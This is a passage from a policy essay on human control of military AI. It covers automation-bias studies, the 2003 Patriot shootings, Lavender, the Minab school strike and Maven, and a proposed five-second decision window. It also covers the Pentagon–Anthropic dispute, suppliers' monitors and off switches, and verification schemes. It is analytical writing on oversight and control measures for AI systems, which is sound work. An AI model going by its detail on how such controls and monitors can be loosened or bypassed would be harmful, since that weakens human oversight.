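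For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than that of 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. Military education may explain the difference, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets had also chosen a military career, and they answered later than the comparison group, after AI tools had become more familiar.

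### How far volunteers resemble operators

Neither experiment reproduces the work of a weapons crew. Holbrook and colleagues designed their task to make the stakes feel high, not to copy how armed forces identify targets. The cadets spent a median of 12 minutes on a survey in return for a small amount of course credit. Real operators have training, colleagues and live video, and they answer for their mistakes.

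Civilian studies suggest that automation bias tends to be weaker or absent when experts do realistic tasks in their own field. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. In all four that did not, experts did tasks that fitted their own field. Three of the nine also used experts on realistic tasks, and the bias was much weaker in those three. Several of the other six relied on online workers who had no stake in the answer and gained by finishing quickly.

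But operators face pressures that an office expert does not, such as fatigue, danger and a commander waiting for results. They may also work with a classifier that is nearly always right, and improving a classifier can make people worse at checking it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

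People can also trust a machine too little. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. By Kahn and colleagues' account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of AI advisers in military ethical dilemmas, participants often dismissed the machine as unfit to give moral advice, and none mentioned following it blindly. Their comments don't show what influenced them. They were also judging what was right, whereas Holbrook's volunteers were judging what they had seen. A soldier might refuse to let software settle the ethics of a strike but still trust it to identify a vehicle as a launcher.

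The experiments show that people can have a strong tendency to give way when they are unsure and get no feedback. They do not show how strong that tendency is in a working unit, so 58 per cent is not an estimate of how often trained crews would give way.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and, ten days later, a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the Patriot crew fired in self-defence.

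A British board of inquiry blamed a combination of overly broad criteria for classifying such missiles, the crew's lack of contact with its headquarters, and the probable failure of the Tornado's identification signal. The board also criticised training that taught crews to react quickly and trust the system. It thought the Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited.

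Accounts differ on how much time the crew had. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, puts it at under ten seconds from detection to impact in an April 2026 policy paper that draws on the Army psychologist John Hawley. The British board said the crew had about a minute to decide. If the board was right, the crew had time to question the label, and haste alone does not explain the shooting. The crew also had no contact with anyone who could have corrected the label.

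After the Tornado was shot down, the Army told crews to keep their launchers on standby so that none could fire until a person took a deliberate step. According to ARI, a tactical director then ordered the launchers to ready status, meaning only to prepare, and the order triggered an automatic engagement. Hawley says the director either did not know the order would do this or had forgotten in the heat of the moment.

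### Lavender and the 20-second review

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli military had used a program called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told him they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. They did so even though they knew the program was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

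The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules required analysts to verify each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also think the reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. Citing later reporting, they attribute the controversy to the level of confidence Israeli commanders would accept.

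The military's denial and Abraham's report may conflict less than they seem, because officers can skip a check that the rules require. If the 20-second figure is right, the reviewers had almost no independent information, since confirming that someone is a man does not show that he is a fighter. If Kahn and colleagues are right, the important human decision was setting the threshold. A commander who accepts one error in ten across 10,000 names has accepted 1,000 errors before any review begins. In either case, approving each name was not the main safeguard.

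### What is known about the Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) gives the fullest account, based on anonymous interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry.

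The school stood on land that had belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound. By 2017 a wall separated it from the base and it had its own entrances, and a 2018 satellite image shows a football pitch and play markings. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, where the site was still labeled as military.

Staff entered the site under that label into the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software, which merges data from more than 150 sources. The site was among the recommended targets for the first day, when American forces hit more than 1,000. Work on target lists that once took hours now took minutes. According to the officials, some personnel at Central Command, which ran the campaign, relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible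 for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's specialists in preventing civilian harm by roughly 90 per cent, and Central Command's team had fallen from ten people to one. None of the specialists reviewed the site, and the officials did not know whether such a review would have caught the mistake.

In an earlier account, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reported in March that analysts had missed public information about the school, and argued that AI would have been unlikely to make that error. The two accounts are compatible, since people let the record go out of date and other people then assumed that the software would notice. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* adds that nothing reported so far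 establishes that an AI system independently decided to attack the school.

| Claim about Minab | What the public evidence supports |
|---|---|
| American missiles hit the school | Officials in the inquiry confirm it, but Washington has not publicly accepted responsibility |
| The targeting data was out of date | Officials and satellite images agree |
| Some staff relied too much on Maven | Officials in the inquiry say so, while Palantir denies that its software was at fault |
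| AI chose to attack the school | No public evidence shows this |
| A slower review would have saved it | Plausible but unproven |

The inquiry's report could settle some of this. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* described the report as nearly complete, though a Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing. The report does not appear to have come out by early December.

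People selected the target at Minab, so the strike was not an autonomous-weapons failure. A permission gate on the missile would not have helped, because the coordinates matched a valid order and the school was missing from the database that any list of protected sites would have drawn on.

Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher who directs a governance institute, told a congressional human rights hearing on military AI that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). She argued that the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system. The other witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, a think tank and a university (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*).

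She was making an argument, not reporting a finding about Minab, but she identified what official assurances leave out. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that Hegseth had told senators that spring, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." On the known facts, that was true at Minab, where humans decided to strike a military compound that was no longer there.

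### A five-second minimum

In its paper, ARI proposes that Congress pass a law requiring a human decision window of at least five seconds before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, provided that Congress was notified. Defensive systems that cannot tolerate any delay would be exempt.

The number comes from research on how quickly people take in a situation, including a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars. ARI concludes from this research that people need at least about three seconds to build even minimal awareness, keep gaining awareness until about seven seconds, and benefit less from extra time after that. But watching traffic is only loosely similar to judging a target. A driver has to see where the other cars are, while an operator has to work out what a vehicle is, who is near it and whether someone is trying to deceive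 the camera.

The supervisor in the earlier 40-second example needed 5 seconds to notice the report and 15 more to judge it. Even an operator already watching the screen could check only a few things in 5 seconds. The answers below are based on judgment rather than measurement.

| What the operator has to check | Possible in five seconds? |
|---|---|
| The munition is aimed at the launcher the operator chose earlier | Yes |
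| The "launcher" is obviously something else, such as a bus | Usually, if the picture is clear |
| The launcher is a decoy | Seldom, without a second sensor |
| The intelligence about nearby buildings is current | No |
| The expected harm to civilians is excessive | No, unless staff worked it out beforehand |

Five seconds is enough time to confirm a decision that someone has already prepared, or to stop a glaring mistake, but not to make the decision. ARI's own paper supports this reading, because it calls the difference between automatic and manual modes meaningless when an engagement lasts ten seconds or less. ARI replies that five seconds is only a minimum, and that operators also need training and a display that shows the basis for each recommendation.

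The rule would have done little in the cases above. The Patriot would probably qualify for the defensive exemption, a 20-second review of a Lavender name is four times the minimum, and at Minab the error entered the target list long before launch.

The rule would mainly affect weapons that attack without human approval. A munition that loses its communications link cannot give an operator the required five seconds, so it would have to hold fire unless its commander had obtained a waiver. Those who want to remove the person would therefore have to justify doing so, which is ARI's best argument for the rule. But ARI also regards jammed communications as the strongest military reason for autonomy. Commanders facing heavy jamming would constantly ask for waivers, which could become normal practice.

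Human approval is meant to be the default in ARI, but the term "decision window" alone could also describe a weapon that fires automatically after five seconds. A law would therefore have to require explicit approval and start the clock when the picture reaches the operator. If the clock started on board the munition, a six-second delay in the link would use up all five seconds before the operator saw anything.

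### Slower approval, or limits and testing

One response to this evidence is to make approval slower and better informed. People in the experiments deferred most when they were unsure, knew nothing about the adviser's record and had no other source to consult, and a force can change all three. It can show the operator the classifier's error rate in similar conditions and the date of the underlying intelligence, and have the operator classify the vehicle before the AI's label appears. The results from the cadets and civilian experts suggest that competent people with a stake in the outcome do better than random volunteers.

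Minab strengthens the case for slow review, because anyone could have found the school. According to Albergotti, it even appeared in Iranian business listings. The building had stood in the same place for years, so the hurry came from the plan of attack rather than the target. A reviewer who spent an afternoon searching online might have saved more than 150 lives. Slow review also limits how many strikes a force can approve in a day, and therefore how many wrongful strikes a single bad database can cause.

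The opposite view is that approving each attack adds little, and that effort should go into advance limits and testing. The person approving an attack usually sees the same information the machine uses, so if the database labels a school as a barracks, even a conscientious officer will approve the strike. People who check accurate machines become complacent, fast machines act before anyone can check them, and jamming cuts the link to the operator. Requiring approval can even do harm if designers and commanders take less care because they expect someone else to check later.

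Ariel Conn, an ethicist who works on military AI, argues similarly in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence to Modern Weaponry* (Boyd, Conn and Trabucco, 2025) that human control may be nearly impossible at the moment of use, when an autonomous weapon is most independent. People have far more control earlier, when they decide what to build, test it and train its users. She points to aviation, where investigators trace a crash through the logs to whoever was responsible for the faulty part or poor training. ARI likewise pairs its five-second rule with a certificate that would be required before any contract and would list a system's training data, known failures and unsuitable uses.

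The Minab case also supports this side. If the analyst's 2019 note had reached the main database, nobody would have needed to catch the error in 2026. The correction would have protected the school from every later strike, regardless of who was on duty.

The evidence favours slow approval when the target will stay in place and the reviewer can get information the machine lacks, as with buildings, bridges and many parked vehicles. Against incoming missiles, a person can approve only by reflex, and without a communications link a person cannot approve at all. In both cases, protection has to come from limits and testing. A launcher that may leave within minutes falls in between, and a short review is worth having there only if exercises with false targets show that reviewers refuse them.

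The two approaches also depend on each other, because the limits determine how many cases reach a person and therefore how much time that person has for each case.

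## Who sets the restrictions and who can lift them

A permission gate enforces whatever rules are loaded into it, so the protection it gives depends on who may change those rules and who can block a change. In the earlier example, the commander barred strikes within 300 metres of the hospital. If a staff officer loads a new file that cuts the distance to 100 metres, the gate will enforce the new limit just as reliably, and the log will record each strike as authorised.

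### Commanders and defence ministries

A commander can tighten or widen a weapon's limits by order, within rules of engagement set at a higher level. More senior officers can widen the limits further, and the defense ministry writes the policy that binds them all. The ministry can enforce a limit on every unit below it and can also lift that limit at any time. In the United States, the defense secretary can rewrite Directive 3000.09 without a vote in Congress, and the deputy secretary can waive the senior review it requires. President Trump has ordered a revision of the directive.

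A force can still make it harder to widen permissions than to tighten them. Suppose any officer on the staff may add a protected site to the munition's map, but removing one takes two signatures, the second from outside the unit that wants the strike. If doctors move into a school, one officer can protect it within a minute. If the commander wants to shrink the ring around the hospital, someone with no stake in hitting the launcher has to agree. Oktenli's rule for sensors, under which permissions are lost quickly and regained slowly, would then apply to the staff as well. The second signature causes delay, and a ministry that dislikes the delay can abolish the requirement.

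In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed his department to put "any lawful use" wording in every contract to buy AI services, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). With that wording, a supplier's own terms no longer restrict the military. The remaining limits are the law and the department's policy, and the department is the first to interpret both.

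### What Congress has required

Congress can bind the department by statute, which overrides a directive, and can refuse to fund a weapon. It has mostly asked for information on autonomous weapons, such as the notices of waivers and of changes to Directive 3000.09. The defence authorisation act for 2026, the annual law that sets military policy, directs the department to develop standard frameworks for assessing AI models and to set up senior governance for advanced AI, according to Oktenli's June article for the Modern War Institute. A commander could learn from a good assessment how often a classifier mistakes a bus for a launcher. But neither measure, as Oktenli describes them, requires a weapon to check its permission before it fires.

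Other proposals have not become law. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by large AI suppliers to the Pentagon. The five-second decision window comes from an advocacy group. Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded hearings in June on whether the military's rush to adopt AI leaves Americans exposed, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*.

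Requirements to notify Congress can discourage waivers, since an official may hesitate to sign one that a hostile committee will read. They do not block a waiver, however, and a committee that objects has to persuade both chambers, and usually the president, to change the law. The statutes that have mattered most so far are two procurement laws on supply-chain sabotage, because the Pentagon used both against an American AI company in 2026.

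### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration now calls the Department of War, asked the company to permit all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

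In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, the company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that fully autonomous weapons may prove critical to national defence. He objected that today's most advanced AI systems are not reliable enough to run such weapons, which need "proper guardrails, which don't exist today". Better technology could therefore, in principle, remove his limit on weapons. He had offered to work with the department on reliability, but it had not accepted.

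Hegseth met Anthropic on 24 February. According to an account the government did not dispute, he called the company's concerns understandable but told it that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power over" the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. On the day of the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving some six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the supply chain risk label and accused the company of trying to seize a veto over military operations. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

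Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote the memorandum that justified the label. He argued that Anthropic could disable the model or change its behaviour during a military operation. He later added that the company's leaders had said, at a meeting in December 2025, that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. If that is accurate, an Anthropic employee would have been a kind of runtime authority control, which would not work for a commander with 90 seconds to decide on a strike. But the California court found no evidence that the company had sought any restriction on operations beyond its usage policy.

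The Pentagon's best argument is that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if the military depends on its product and the supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Thayer (2026) makes this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backs the Pentagon in this case. Voters who dislike the limits can also remove a government but not a company's management. A company can answer that it is only declining to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe, and that the department is free to buy elsewhere. Many critics objected more to the punishment than to the Pentagon's wish for another supplier. A letter to Hegseth that Senator Markey's office (2026) published called the threats a "chilling abuse of government power".

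Anthropic could enforce very little. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the limits on use were purely contractual. Once the company has delivered a model, it cannot alter it, shut it down or see the military's prompts. The government version of Claude has a monitor that scores each prompt for risk, but the monitor cannot intervene and Anthropic cannot see the scores. A breach of the usage policy could therefore have gone unnoticed. In practice, the company's power was to train the model before delivery and to refuse to supply the next one.

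### Two rulings under two laws

Anthropic challenged the label in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. It won in California on 27 August 2026 and lost in the appeals court for the District of Columbia on 25 September.

| | California district court | D.C. appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the code governing the armed forces | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
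| Whose conduct can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage, add unwanted functions maliciously, or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage, add unwanted functions maliciously, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Outcome | For Anthropic on most claims | For the Pentagon, by two votes to one |

The difference in wording explains much of the split. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the appeals court held that Anthropic "manipulated" Claude, in the ordinary sense of the word, by training it to refuse certain tasks. The majority had no reason to doubt that the company meant well, but ruled that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing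 that "manipulate", like the words around it in the law, should cover only subversive or deceptive acts. She warned that the government could now label any contractor a supply chain risk if it enforces restrictions the government dislikes.

The courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted, and no difference in wording explains that disagreement. The California judge found unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. She noted that Michael had emailed Amodei on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, to say that the two sides were "very close here", which is hard to reconcile with suspecting the company of sabotage. The appeals court found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract dispute, not the company's public statements.

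The second ruling could reach well beyond Anthropic. National Law Review points out that it might cover a software firm that can push updates or cut off a customer for not paying. A firm that sold the army a permission gate and could still update the gate's rules would seem to fit too.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the court agrees, the Pentagon can keep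 Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work for it.

### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline ran out. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI lists a ban on directing autonomous weapons among its "red lines" and argues that its safeguards are stronger than Anthropic's were.

| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's published terms |
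|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Prohibited for lethal use | Prohibited where law, regulation or department policy requires human control |
| Where the model runs | On the department's or a contractor's systems | Only in the cloud, with safety software that OpenAI runs |
| What the company can see or change | Nothing after delivery | It can run and update classifiers that check for breaches |

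The contract clause is weaker than the red line. Directive 3000.09 does not require a human in the loop, so the clause forbids nothing where no other rule requires human control. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so a later change could not loosen it. The published wording only partly supports this. The sentence on testing cites the directive by its 2023 date, but the sentence on autonomous weapons refers to department policy without a date.

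The cloud requirement is more restrictive. A munition that has lost its link cannot reach a model in a data centre, so OpenAI's model could not choose targets for the jammed munition over the valley. OpenAI also states that fully autonomous weapons would require its model to run on the device. That overlooks software that assigns targets to drones from elsewhere, the case that worried the CSIS researchers Bondar and Mande. With a working link, such software could run in the cloud, and OpenAI's classifiers and staff would have to detect what it was doing.

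OpenAI's contract gave the department more freedom than Anthropic was willing to give. But OpenAI kept more control in practice, because it operates the system and can watch for breaches. It can end the contract if it finds one.

### The rule against suppliers' off switches

In his June memorandum, NSPM-11, Trump directs the military and intelligence agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no commercial entity can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, disable or degrade it, or "materially modify" it without the government's knowledge and approval.

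It is unclear whether the approval applies only to modifying a system or also to disabling it. If it applies only to modifying, no supplier may hold an off switch, but if it also covers disabling, a supplier may hold one provided the government agrees to its use. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) supports the broader reading, since it describes a ban on disabling, degrading or modifying a system "without prior approval". OpenAI might then keep its right to update its classifiers if the Pentagon approved the updates. Its right to end the contract is harder to reconcile with the memorandum if troops have come to depend on the model.

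Agencies must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policy. Agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year and must report each one to two presidential advisers within 30 days. The memorandum gives nobody a right to sue an agency for misapplying it.

None of this forbids permission gates. The same clause requires military AI to be "controllable", which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, and a gate that the military owns would help to meet that requirement. The rule does exclude, at least without government approval, a gate whose key stays with the manufacturer. The military has good reasons to refuse such a gate, since an enemy might hack or bribe the manufacturer, or the manufacturer might go bankrupt during a war. But if the military holds every key, it can lift every limit,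 and the manufacturer cannot stop a use that it considers unlawful.

### States and the UN weapons talks

A treaty could bind a ministry from outside. Support for a treaty text has widened beyond the 42 states whose joint statement of September 2025 backed meaningful human control. By August 2026, more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the draft text that UN experts had been preparing, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups. Some of these states have declared a military interest in autonomous weapons.

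The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly or whose effects people cannot predict, and restrict the rest. Stop Killer Robots wants something similar, with a ban on weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Either proposal would ban a drone that targets soldiers but could allow a munition that targets only launchers.

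The United States, Russia and Israel led the opposition. Opponents have generally argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. The experts' draft called for "context appropriate human judgment and control", ThePrint reported in March, but the American delegation reportedly wanted "good faith human judgment and care" instead. A commander could satisfy the American wording, like the directive's own standard, before launch.

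The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a new rule. In early September 2026, the expert group agreed on elements of a possible instrument but did not settle whether it would be binding. The convention's review conference met in Geneva for five days in November. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, and around 100 states supported binding rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

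Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the UN conference settled on the word "develop" after some delegations objected to "negotiate". Experts now have two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The Red Cross called it a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a General Assembly committee only a month earlier.

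That majority could write a treaty elsewhere, without the states that object. In Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*, Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch argues that the bans on landmines and cluster munitions created norms that major powers eventually followed, although some objected at first. Several European states have recently withdrawn from the landmine treaty over the threat from Russia, which weakens her example and shows that a state can leave a treaty just when it most wants the weapon.

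### How inspectors could verify human control

States will be slower to give up a weapon if they cannot tell whether their rivals have done so. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, written for a committee of experts on robot arms control, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) argued that a ban on every armed vehicle without a crew would be simple to check, because inspectors could see that a vehicle had no room for people. A ban that allows remote control and forbids only autonomous firing is much harder to check, since the same drone can do both.

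Changing a drone from human control to autonomous operation, or back, may take only a software switch. Even if inspectors read all of the drone's code, the army could load a different version the next day. Few armies would allow such an inspection, because an enemy could use the code to learn how to deceive the weapon. Gubrud and Altmann concluded that nobody can realistically verify that software has no autonomous option.

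Large programmes were expected to be hard to hide, because potent autonomous weapons need extensive testing. That argument is now somewhat weaker, because armies in Ukraine already use drones that navigate and follow targets by themselves, and could do much of the remaining testing in simulation.

Gubrud and Altmann therefore proposed checking the attacks rather than the software, in five steps:

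1. When an operator orders an attack, the console stores what was on the screen, a video of the operator's hands, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander.
2. A "glass box", a recording device whose design is public, stores the time and a hash of that record. A hash is a short string computed from the data, and it no longer matches if anyone changes even one bit.
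3. The console sends the string to a second glass box on the weapon, which also detects the shot and notes its time.
4. Inspectors regularly collect the strings, which reveal nothing about the operation. The state keeps the records themselves.
5. If someone alleges an autonomous attack, the state produces the record. Inspectors recompute the hash and check that the order came before the shot.

Suppose the console's box recorded an order at 14:07:40 and the weapon's box recorded a shot at 14:08:05. If the hash matches, that is good evidence that a person ordered the attack. If the weapon's box shows a shot but no string from any console, the state needs to explain why the weapon fired.

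The scheme has the same weaknesses as a gate's log. A loitering munition destroys its own box and jamming can block the string, so an honest state might lack half of its proof. The record also cannot show that the operator thought about the order. A state that wanted to cheat could leave some weapons unregistered or refuse to open its records.

The same method could show who had loosened a gate, though Gubrud and Altmann do not propose this. If the glass box also stored a hash of the gate's rule file at each strike, inspectors could later establish which limits had applied, including whether someone had cut the ring around the hospital from 300 metres to 100 that morning.

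Gubrud and Altmann point out that states regularly respect some bans that have no compliance measures, such as those on expanding bullets and blinding lasers. Those weapons would rarely decide a battle, but a drone that keeps working under jamming might, so a state would have more to gain by cheating.

### Whether gates would restrain weapons or spread them

Oktenli expects permission gates to speed up the use of autonomous weapons, which he considers a benefit. He argues that commanders cannot confidently deploy a system if they cannot limit what it may attack. He compares gates to gun safeties and flight-line procedures, which let armies use dangerous technology routinely. The case of the small American search munition, which the Pentagon shelved for fear of unintended attacks, supports his argument. A gate that reliably kept the munition inside a small area for a short time might have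 overcome that fear.

Supporters of a ban can use the same case against him. If fear of accidents kept that munition out of service, a gate would have removed an effective restraint. The gate's protection might also be temporary, because a ministry that buys 10,000 munitions for their strict gates can order the gates loosened later, when the factories are running and the war is going badly. More missions could cancel out the fall in wrongful strikes per mission. Governments could cite their gates as a reason why no treaty is needed, and companies could declare that the missing guardrails now exist. A gate still cannot determine whether someone is surrendering or whether an attack is proportionate.

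Supporters of gates reply that autonomous weapons are coming anyway. Jamming pushes both sides in Ukraine towards autonomy with or without gates, and the states that opposed binding rules in Geneva include some of those most likely to use such weapons. If those states refused to join a treaty, a gate on a munition might still protect a village in one of their wars, whereas the treaty would not, at least until the norm Coyle hopes for took hold.

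Both sides could be right about different armies. An army losing drones to heavy jamming would probably field the munition even without a gate, in which case adding one can only restrict what the munition does on each flight. A peacetime force that fears a scandal is more likely to field the munition only if it has a gate, so adding one could bring a new weapon into use. For that force, the ban's supporters have the better argument.

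The two remedies also conflict less than the dispute suggests. The Red Cross's proposed prohibition on weapons that target people would need no gate, since states would give those weapons up. Its proposed restrictions on the remaining weapons would have to work in flight after the communications link is lost, and a gate is one of the few ways to enforce limits on area and time.
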